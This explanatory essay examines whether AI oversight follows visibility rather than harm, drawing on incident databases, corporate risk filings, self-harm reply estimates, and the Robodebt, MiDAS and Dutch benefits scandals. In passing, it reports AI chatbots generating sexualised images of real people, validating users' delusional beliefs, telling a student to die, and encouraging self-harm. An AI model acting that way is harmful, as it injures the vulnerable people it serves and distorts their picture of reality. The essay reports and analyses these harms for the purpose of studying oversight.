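# Does AI oversight follow visibility rather than harm?

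## What would it mean for AI oversight to follow visibility rather than harm?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what AI systems do to people and stopping the harmful part. Legislators write the rules, regulators and courts apply them, and researchers and journalists do much of the investigating. None of them has the staff to examine every system, so they have to choose. A common worry is that they focus on a few well-known products, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and give much less attention to the software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or handles insurance claims. This worry may be partly wrong. Two cases help clarify what it claims.

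On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, generated by Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Users of the social network X were already asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in real photographs, and the requests surged after Musk's post. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, the New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

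The other case began in the spring of 2020, when a woman over 55 applied to iTutorGroup, a company that hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. The company's software rejected her immediately. About a day later, according to the trade publication HR Dive, she submitted the same application with a more recent date of birth and was offered an interview. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against job discrimination. *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, records that the agency sued in May 2022. The EEOC (2023) alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, including more than 200 qualified applicants. iTutorGroup denied the allegation and settled for $365,000, or roughly $1,800 per person. The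 other applicants could not have learned from an ordinary rejection that they were turned down because of their age.

One regulator moved within days and another took two years to get to court, but the two cases do not show that oversight has its priorities backwards. The Grok episode was very harmful as well as very visible, and it hurt far more people than iTutorGroup did. (It is also a stretch to call iTutorGroup an AI case. The law firm Seyfarth points out that the press described it that way, while the complaint alleged only a rule about birth dates.) The cases do show that some harms are much harder to discover than others, since iTutorGroup's rule came to light only because one applicant happened to try a second birth date.

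The worry holds only if the hidden cases are large or numerous. A bigger candidate is Mobley v. Workday, which is before a federal court in California. The first named plaintiff alleges more than 100 rejections from companies that used Workday's screening tools. HR Dive reported that in 2025 the court preliminarily certified a nationwide group claim of age discrimination. Workday contests the suit. A June 2026 ruling dealt with Workday's motion to dismiss and, as lawyers at Duane Morris stress, did not settle the merits. No court has yet determined whether the tools wrongly rejected a great many people or very few.

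### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws usually define frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them. The provider is the organisation that supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on or for other people. In an example from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company. OpenAI is the provider ("developer" in the paper), the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer.

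Scrutiny means the laws, staff time, investigations, testing and press coverage that people direct at a system or a company. Salience is how readily an event or a system comes to the notice of the public, the press and officials. A system can be widely known before it is in everyday use, or be in use while few people know of it. In the survey of 3,513 UK residents behind the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 93% had heard of driverless cars, which were not yet part of everyday life in Britain. Only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, though both were already in use. These figures measure only public awareness, which can be low without scrutiny being low, since benefits officials may know about the software.

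These terms make the claim testable. Oversight follows visibility rather than harm if, among systems that do about equal harm, the more salient ones get much more scrutiny, and if, among equally salient systems, the more harmful ones get little more. A regulator's rapid response to a scandal that also did great harm isn't evidence either way, because we would expect it whether oversight followed visibility or harm.

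### Counting harm

An exposure is an occasion on which a system could harm someone: one decision, one conversation, one mile of driving. Aggregate harm is then the number of exposures, times the share that cause harm, times the average severity:

H = N × r × s

In an invented example, an automated system makes 50 million decisions a year. Errors in 0.2% of them each cost someone $300, so 100,000 people lose a total of $30 million. In the same year, a famous chatbot has one spectacular failure that costs $5 million. The chatbot's failure leads the news for a week, while the decision system gets no coverage despite doing six times as much damage.

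The second kind of harm is diffuse, meaning that it falls on many people who each lose little or cannot tell that a system caused the loss. Few people will hire a lawyer over $300, and many of the 100,000 will not know they have anything to complain about.

The example is sensitive to the error rate, r, however. If r falls to one in 3,000 and everything else stays the same, the two harms are equal. At one in 5,000, the headline event is worse. The case for worrying about a quiet system therefore depends on r, which is usually in records that only the deployer holds, if anyone has measured it. Outsiders can often guess N from a company's customer numbers and can form some idea of s. What the system replaced also matters. If human clerks used to get 0.3% of the same decisions wrong, the software has reduced the harm. The 100,000 people are still harmed, but the reduction bears on whether a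 regulator should want the system switched off.

The formula also needs severity in a single unit, but there is no agreed way to compare losing $300 with having a fake nude picture of oneself posted online. And because s is an average, it may be dominated by a catastrophe that happens once in a billion exposures. Data from years without one won't reveal it, however much data we have.

Some harms do not fit the formula. Hoffmann mentions how overreliance on AI affects education and how AI companions affect human relationships, and neither effect comes in separate, countable incidents. The formula also covers only harms that have already happened. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes harms, which are realised negative impacts, from hazards, which are possibilities of future harm. Applying the formula to hazards means replacing the observed rate r with a probability,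 and people who agree on every past event can disagree about that probability by a factor of a thousand.

### Famous systems also do quiet harm

Visibility depends on the event as well as the system, so AI doesn't divide neatly into famous frontier models with visible failures and obscure scoring tools with invisible ones. ChatGPT is famous, but most of whatever harm it does in ordinary conversation would still be diffuse, and so hard to see.

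The best evidence on this comes from a rival product, Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or take over decisions the user would want to make personally. The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, such as confirming a user's elaborate beliefs about persecution, which occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

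Even a rate that low can mean many conversations. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If each had one conversation a week and one in a thousand went this way, that would be 800,000 conversations a week. The conversation count and the rate are only illustrative, and ChatGPT may behave differently from Claude. Most of these conversations would probably cause no harm, since the ratings measure the potential for harm. The researchers could seldom see what users did next, but they did find some who had acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages it had written for them.

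This kind of harm is hard to oversee because the users were not complaining. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. A regulator who waited for complaints would hear least about these conversations, even while watching the company closely for other reasons, such as how its newest model performs on hacking tests.

Part of the Grok episode got less attention. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X went far beyond Grok, which was only the best known of several sources.

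### Five explanations

Suppose scrutiny does turn out to be uneven. There are at least five reasons why it might be, and they call for different remedies.

The worry that oversight follows visibility assumes that salience is the cause. Officials act on what reaches them, and vivid events reach them first. Ofcom writes on its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), that the investigation followed "widespread reports" about Grok. According to the same page, Ofcom found during the investigation that accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could sometimes reach pornography behind an age gate, a fault unrelated to the reports. X fixed it, and in October 2026 Ofcom narrowed the case, which is still open, to illegal content. Because people find faults where they look, any tally of known harm will lean towards companies already under scrutiny and make that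 scrutiny look better aimed than it was.

Investigators may instead pursue the cases that are easiest to prove. Grok posted its pictures in public, where a newspaper could count them. The rule that the EEOC alleged iTutorGroup used was so crude that one person could expose it by applying with two different birth dates. That test would not expose a system that ranks applicants on hundreds of weak signals. In January 2026 job seekers sued Eightfold, another supplier of hiring software, claiming that it did not let applicants see or correct the information it held on them (Fortune, 2026). Eightfold says the suit has no merit. If the applicants are right, people in their position lack the evidence they would need to start building a case.

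Legal powers also limit what a regulator can investigate, however alarmed its staff are. The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users share material with each other, so Ofcom could investigate X over images that Grok posted on the social network. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, where a user talks only to the chatbot.

People who fear a future catastrophe would direct scrutiny towards hazards. Someone who thinks that a coming model could help to build a biological weapon will want to examine it before release, when it has harmed nobody. Using a public database of AI incidents, Hoffmann finds that harm so far correlates only weakly with a model's capability. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses capability to predict today's harms, but much less of a problem for people worried about an event that has not happened yet.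 Whether their worry justifies the extra scrutiny needs a separate argument.

The most mundane explanation is that regulators watch the big laboratories because there are fewer of them, just as tax authorities like to collect from employers rather than from each worker. A handful of companies train frontier models, and a small team can know all of them, while thousands of businesses build products on those models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) concedes that it may be neither feasible nor useful to hold most of those businesses to the safety practices of frontier developers.

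| Explanation | Where scrutiny should be heaviest | What should shift it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Famous names and vivid events, whatever the size of the harm | A burst of news coverage, and then its fading |
| Ease of proof | Public outputs and crude rules, at obscure firms too | Access to records, or a whistleblower |
| Legal powers | Whatever a statute covers, with a sharp break at its edge | A change in the law, with or without news |
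| Fear of catastrophe | The most capable models, even unreleased ones with few users | New evidence of what models can do |
| Low cost of watching few firms | Any market with few suppliers, famous or not | The arrival of many new suppliers |

Nearly every explanation in the table predicts heavy scrutiny of a company like OpenAI, so more examples of regulators pursuing OpenAI will not show which explanation is right. Cases where the explanations make different predictions are more useful. A little-known vendor whose software screens applicants for thousands of employers can be monitored at low cost but is not salient. If regulators ignore it, cost did not drive their decision. A harmless but embarrassing blunder by a famous chatbot should attract officials only if salience matters. iTutorGroup, a small case against an obscure company, fits ease of proof far better than salience, though it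 is only one case and a victim had to start it.

One explanation can also contribute to another. If legislators write a statute during a scandal, the regulator who later applies it is following a law that was itself a response to the news. When legislators acted therefore matters as much as the text they passed.

Uneven scrutiny is not necessarily a mistake. If regulators spend 80% of their hours on systems that cause 20% of the harm, those systems may cause so little harm because regulators watch them closely. The other 80% of the harm may be of a kind that private lawsuits handle tolerably well, or that inspectors could not reduce at an acceptable cost. A well-publicised penalty may also deter many companies that the regulator never visits. The value of the next inspection depends on how much harm it would prevent, and a system's share of past harm is only a rough guide to that.

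## Which AI harms get recorded, and how many do not?

To check whether scrutiny follows harm, we would need a measure of harm that does not depend on visibility, and nobody has a good one for AI. The nearest substitute is the incident database, a public collection of reported cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The people who run these databases take most of their cases from the news, so their totals are skewed towards harms that journalists noticed. Researchers have recently tried to measure this skew, and to estimate at least one kind of harm without relying on the news.

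### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six successive filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm and then recognise AI as its cause (attribution). Somebody must make a record that survives (recording), and the record must reach a person who reports it (disclosure). The database must pick up the report (capture), and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

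Some AI harms are easy to record. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a case that *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example. The student could see that a chatbot had written the message, and the conversation itself was a record of the harm. A screenshot like that is easy to pass to a reporter, a story about Google is easy for a database's contributors to find, and editors would easily recognize the case as an AI incident.

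Mengesha and colleagues imagine a harm that goes unrecorded. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. Each borrower sees one refusal, and finding the pattern requires comparing thousands of applicants. A borrower who suspects unfairness may blame a bank clerk rather than software. The lender has the evidence in its files but little reason to label it as harm, and even less to publish it. No single borrower can afford to sue. If a local newspaper did cover the story, contributors to an incident database who read mostly English might miss it. The database's editors might also decide that a scoring formula is not AI, or that a bias lasting years is not an "incident". In the scenario, the lender eventually replaces the model and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

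Lawsuits over biased software, like the one against iTutorGroup, fall between these extremes. Mengesha and colleagues give these lawsuits, and problems that academics find but journalists don't, a moderate chance of entering a database.

A case must pass all six filters to enter the database, so the chances of passing each one multiply. If one kind of harm has a 95% chance of passing each filter it reaches, about 74% (0.95⁶) of such harms are recorded. If another kind has a 50% chance each time, only 1.6% are. With these invented percentages, the database could hold equal numbers of the two harms even though the second was 47 times as common.

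The unrecorded harm may be small. The database would also contain nothing about the credit model if the model treated everyone fairly, so a lack of records is only weak evidence that a system is safe and no evidence that it is dangerous.

### Who fills the databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on contributors to submit articles about alleged harms or near harms involving AI. Anyone can submit one, and editors decide whether it belongs. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most of these people sent in news stories they had come across, though some set up keyword alerts.

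Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, add that the most prolific submitters are or have been editors of the database. One person's reading habits could therefore change the number of incidents recorded. The most common source was the Guardian, followed by the Verge and the New York Times. Companies seldom add their own accounts. Richards and colleagues report that the developer or deployer responded publicly to only 5.8% of new incidents in the period after the AIID began to track responses.

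The AIID has been growing faster lately. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026, which brought the series to 1618. The November 2025 roundup covered 101 over three months, and the February 2026 roundup covered 108. The numbering implies another 109 from February to April. The three-month count was nearly flat for nine months and then rose by about a third. The increase could come from more harm, more news coverage or more hours of editing.

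The other large database, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, is run by software. It comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, a hazard being an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and everything else, and another model checks each new case against existing ones for duplicates.

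This method covers far more news than volunteers can, but it produces a less tidy list. The software collects articles about an event for four days, and later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that journalists often return to a story months or years afterwards, so one incident can become several entries. The entries also vary widely. Those from 9 and 10 November 2026 include a fraudster who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts, and a German official's forecast of job losses over the next 15 years. Low-profile systems do sometimes appear. One entry from the same days concerns a proposed Bulgarian system that would flag disability decisions for review, which got into the news because the country's ombudsman objected to it.

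A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), sorts its cases by country and sector. Agarwal and Nene found that 47% of its 905 cases in May 2024 came from the United States and 2.3% from India. Media, entertainment, sports and the arts made up 21% of the cases, and banking and financial services made up 4.4%. Heavier use of AI in America may explain part of the gap between countries. The sector figures are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many automated decisions banks make or how many of them go wrong.

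Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases are missing from a list by comparing it with a second list. If list A has 100 cases, list B has 80 and 40 appear on both, then A includes half of B's cases. If A also includes half of all cases, the total is 200. This calculation works only if the lists are independent. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and the OECD monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Comparing the two also could not reveal harms that never reach a journalist.

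### Why the counts go up

In the formula for aggregate harm, N is the number of exposures and r is the share that cause harm. Let p be the chance that a harm gets into a database. The number of recorded cases is then

C = N × r × p

The databases count cases without weighing the losses, so C does not reflect severity. C may double because people use AI twice as much, because AI causes harm twice as often per use, or because journalists and editors catch twice as large a share of the harms. A change of method can also alter p. The OECD switched to language models for sorting in November 2024 and has been applying the new method to older entries to make the years comparable.

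In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) examined whether incidents were growing as fast as use. They built an index of incidents from AI Incident Database (AIID) cases, lawsuits, and misuse figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic. A second index combined users, messages, computing volume and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose about 3.8-fold and the usage index about 19-fold. Incidents also grew more slowly than use in 44 of 45 variants that left out one or two of the data sources.

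Those figures mean that r × p fell by about 80%. AI became roughly five times safer per use if p stayed constant, but if r stayed constant, the chance of recording any given harm fell to about a fifth of what it was. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the extra attention AI now gets. If so, some of the apparent improvement comes from harms going unrecorded. They also call the validity of their incident index weak, because it mixes harms that happened with misuse that companies blocked. The index also leaves out lawsuits over hiring algorithms and credit scoring unless a language model or other generative AI was involved. The result is therefore some evidence about chatbots, but very little about the systems that people worry are overlooked.

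The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which can happen simply because there is more AI news overall. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share of coverage while others are losing it. A theme can lose share even as the number of people harmed by such incidents rises.

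### Estimating bad replies about self-harm

Conversations with chatbots are private, so news stories can't show how often a chatbot responds badly to someone in crisis. Mengesha and colleagues use other data to estimate the number of conversations per calendar year in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

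The estimate starts with the number of users. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were in the United States. Scaling up to include rival chatbots gives about 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.

The next input is the share of users in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations that contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If each of them has one such conversation a week, there were about 51,000 a week in January 2024 and 365,000 a week in December 2025. The yearly totals are about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

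The last input is the share of replies that go wrong. ChatGPT's default model changed twice in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI published test results for each version. Mengesha and colleagues use these results to estimate that 60% of replies were undesirable up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying the inputs month by month gives 2.4 million conversations with a harmful reply in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

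| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposures) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share of exposures with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |
| Matching cases in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

By this estimate, the number of harmful replies rose by two-thirds, while the risk in any one conversation nearly halved. Someone who looked only at the AIID would conclude that the problem had become six times worse. Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "mitigating" when more people are exposed but each exposure is less dangerous. When they allowed for errors in their inputs, 59% of simulations fit that label. In 32% the trends were too unclear to classify, and in 10% both exposure and the rate of harm rose.

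The weakest input is the share of bad replies. OpenAI measured it on conversations it chose because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Mengesha and colleagues apply these rates to every conversation about suicide or self-harm, so the true numbers are probably much lower. If ordinary conversations go wrong a tenth as often as the selected ones, the totals are 240,000 and 400,000.

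The trend could still be accurate despite this problem, because an exaggeration that stays the same in both years cancels out. Some evidence supports this. On OpenAI's hard cases, the share of replies that fell short of its standards dropped from 23% for the August 2025 model to 9% for the October model, a fall of about 61%. OpenAI estimates that the rate fell by 65% in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes two other self-harm tests, in which failures fell by a little under half.

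The larger drop in the estimate came earlier, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and it fell from 60% to 8%, a decrease of 87%. But clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the October model for OpenAI, on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, found only 52% fewer undesired answers. Mengesha and colleagues had to infer some of their percentages because OpenAI gave several results only as graphs or relative changes, and they had no data for models older than GPT-4o.

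Exposures in December 2025 were about seven times those in January 2024. If the rate of harmful replies fell by 87% over those two years, the monthly number was about the same at the end as at the beginning, and most of 2025's 4 million came before August. If the rate fell by 52%, the monthly number more than tripled. Both percentages rest on OpenAI's data, and a yearly total doesn't show the difference between these monthly trends. It therefore seems fairly likely that the risk per conversation fell, but it is much less clear whether the total harm was still rising by the end of 2025.

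Mengesha and colleagues also assume that the 0.15% figure, which comes from ChatGPT alone in October 2025, applies to two whole years and to every other chatbot. Google had not published an equivalent figure for Gemini. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, is popular with teenagers and may have a very different rate. OpenAI also counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is narrower than what Mengesha and colleagues ask about, and admits that its detection system produces false alarms.

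It is also unclear how much harm an undesired reply does, so an estimate of how often a safeguard failed can't show how many people were injured. OpenAI counts replies that do not fully meet its own standards, and the clinicians it hired agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Many of the people who got a poor reply will have come to no harm, and some who got a good one might have been worse off without it.

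Half of the AIID's 12 matches for 2025, by contrast, concern individual suicides, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Another three report safety tests in which chatbots gave dangerous answers, and the remaining three describe the problem in general terms. In the OECD monitor, 77 entries for 2025 matched the question, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories. Dividing 12 by 4 million would not give a recording rate, because the 4 million are bad replies, while many of the 12 are reports of harm to particular people. Estimating how many injuries the databases miss would require an independent count of injuries, which does not exist.

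Even this rough method fails for many harms. Mengesha and colleagues could not use it to classify cyberattacks or scams that use deepfakes (fake video or audio made with AI). Criminals don't announce their attempts, and most failed attacks go unreported, so there is no usable figure for exposures.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Some of the worst cases can't be identified by judging each reply by itself, so a count of bad replies can miss them. In a later update on how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, OpenAI writes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or hidden in otherwise ordinary chat. A chatbot might also give hundreds of replies that are each acceptable but together leave a lonely person more dependent on it.

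The best evidence on how databases treat such harm concerns children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly threatened to. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Each incident has one code for the harm to the child and another for the harm to society.

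The largest group of individual harms, with 475 incidents, concerned children's dignity and how others portrayed them. Sexualised depictions accounted for 316 of these and sexual exploitation for 131. Psychological harm came next with 409 incidents, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The coding scheme also had a category for desensitisation, a gradual numbing to disturbing material, but no incidents fell into it.

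Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of what hurts children most. Growing dependence on a chatbot, or subtle persuasion over months, rarely produces an event that anyone could report. A slow harm can still be recorded if it ends in such an event. In one of their examples, a 14-year-old died by suicide after talking with a Character.AI persona for several months, possibly without any single message crossing a safety threshold. The researchers coded the case as loss of life, based on its outcome, and it became public only after the death. If a child goes through something similar and survives, there may be no event to record.

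Jiao and colleagues make a good argument that the databases undercount slow harm, but they don't measure how much is missed. They infer the undercount from how reporting works and had no separate survey of children to compare with. The 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use show that some slow harms do get recorded. Two researchers coded a sample of incidents, and they agreed on the type of harm only well enough to support tentative conclusions. Small differences between the categories therefore mean little, but sexual images dominate by too much for coding errors to explain.

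### What companies tell investors

If the news misses a harm, the company responsible might still disclose it. Few laws require public reports of AI incidents, but US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies can be held liable for misleading statements in these disclosures, so they have a reason to write them carefully.

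Allmendinger and colleagues used the filings to test which AI harms companies mention. They combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, then removed duplicates and entries without actual harm, leaving 9,001 incidents since 2016. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident. They used language models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or false information, and checked samples by hand. They had suitable filings from both before and after the event for 1,901 incidents. An incident counted as disclosed if the company's next regular filing mentioned that type of risk, or if the company reported the specific incident.

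By this test, companies had disclosed about half of the incidents, but the share ranged from 67% for system failures, in which software makes errors, breaks down or is compromised by an attack, to 2% for social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned in its filings the type of risk behind Gemini's message to the student. It did not mention the type behind another event that month, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

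Large companies might list so many risks that some match their incidents by luck. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and counted how many the company would have disclosed beforehand. By chance, companies would have disclosed 29% of social system harms, but they actually disclosed 1%. The gap also appeared within single companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

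They argue that a harm enters the filings when somebody can make the company pay for it. A crash brings lawsuits and recalls, whereas no individual can easily sue over the decline of the news media. That would be a bias toward costly harms, which is different from a bias toward visible ones. The Turkish case was public enough to enter a database, but a story can be famous without costing the company much. The study measured disclosures, not costs, so it can't rule out that some of the missing risks were expensive. An omission also doesn't mean that a company broke the law, because the filings exist to protect investors.

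Disclosure has also improved for some of the harms that people expect companies to hide. In cases where AI reinforced prejudice against a group or exposed people to toxic content, companies failed to mention the relevant risk 85% of the time before 2024 and 3% of the time since. Some of that progress may be boilerplate, since in almost half of the valid matches the company had written only a general sentence about its AI as a whole. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Disclosure of social system harms hardly changed, with the relevant risk missing in 99% of cases before 2024 and 96% since.

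These percentages cover only incidents that had already reached the news, so they exclude cases like the credit model that nobody noticed. They also leave out privately held companies such as OpenAI, which has more incidents in the databases than any company in the study except Alphabet. Within the study, disclosure was poorest among companies that only deployed somebody else's AI. They had mentioned the relevant type of risk beforehand in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for providers. Banks and employers that buy their screening software are also deployers, and their customers and applicants are unlikely to learn about the software from the news either.

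## How much damage have automated systems done before anyone intervened?

Courts and official inquiries can sometimes establish how much harm a system did before someone stopped it, because they can make an organisation open its files. We can't learn this from incident databases. Courts and inquiries have done this for three government systems, in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands. Each system wrongly identified tens of thousands of people or more as owing the state money. The lawsuit against Workday raises similar questions about a private company but has produced few answers so far.

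### Robodebt

Many Australian welfare payments are fortnightly and shrink as the recipient earns more. Recipients reported their earnings each fortnight. The tax office also had earnings figures from employers, but these often covered a whole year. From 2015, the welfare agency compared the two. If they disagreed and the recipient did not supply better evidence, the agency's system divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings. The scheme built on this method, called income averaging, became known as Robodebt.

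A student might earn A$13,000 from July to December, lose the job, and claim benefits from January to June while truthfully reporting no income. Averaging the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rate), the student appears to have been overpaid by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and gets a bill for A$2,600 despite owing nothing.

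Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay all year, so the errors affected people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. Peter Whiteford, the Royal Commission's expert on the subject, called the practice "completely flawed" in The Conversation and noted that students were especially at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

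Robodebt used no machine learning, and a clerk could have done the calculation by hand. Automation let the government do the calculation and send the bills on a huge scale. By the run-up to Christmas 2016, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

*Accountability and justice* (2022), an Australian Senate committee report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Labor government that set up the later inquiry put the number of victims at more than 500,000, in a Prime Minister's statement that also attacked the previous Liberal government. The New Daily (2026) reports that some people went without food or took their own lives.

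In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income did not fit the social security law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government carried on until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. That same month, the first class action began and the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful.

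Repayment has taken longer than the scheme lasted. According to a timeline in The Conversation, the government agreed in November 2020 to return A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest. The Royal Commission's 2023 findings led the claimants to reopen that settlement, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for it, so the average is A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027. Claimants who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about 12 years after the mass mailings began. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

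### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. One of its methods closely resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported what a worker had earned over three months, and the system spread the total evenly across the weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job in February and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have been working while claiming them.

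The system then decided whether the person had lied, which Robodebt did not do. The agency sent a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked, and allowed ten days for a reply. If the claimant didn't answer, the system could make a finding of fraud with no human involved. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so a claimant accused over US$3,000 of benefits could owe US$15,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

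This system also used fixed rules, not machine learning. The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part, or about 44,000 wrong findings in total. Many false accusations therefore went through even when a person was involved. The difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much human review helped, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

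The agency stopped the computer-only findings in August 2015, after a federal lawsuit and critical press coverage earlier that year. It refunded about US$21 million after the review, but getting anything beyond a refund took far longer. Grant Bauserman, one of the people accused, sued the agency on 9 September 2015, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's case file (2021). The state argued that the claimants had missed state law's six-month deadline for such cases. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, according to the Lansing news service Gongwer. The same court had to rule again, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), before the claimants could seek damages. The ACLU of Michigan, which had filed a brief supporting them, says the decision lets most people sue for money when a state officer violates their state constitutional rights. A US$20 million settlement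 followed in October 2022, seven years after the suit began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare subsidy, and parents must cover part of the cost themselves. For years the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a parent received €10,000 but could prove paying only €800 of their €1,000 share, the authority could reclaim the full €10,000, even though the child had been in childcare.

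In 2013, the authority began using a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had discriminated by using whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies at once and stopped payments to hundreds of parents on the suspicion that an agency was fraudulent.

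The all-or-nothing rule caused the ruin in this scandal, which is commonly described as one about an algorithm. The rule predated the model, and officials and judges applied it. The model only helped to choose whom officials examined. If the model had been perfectly fair, the ruin would have been spread more evenly. A proportionate rule would have kept the harm from most of the model's mistakes small, though the discrimination would have remained.

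Parents had been complaining since 2014 when the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one group of them in August 2017. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL began covering the story in earnest in September 2018. In October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, stopped supporting the all-or-nothing rule. A parliamentary inquiry reported on the "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

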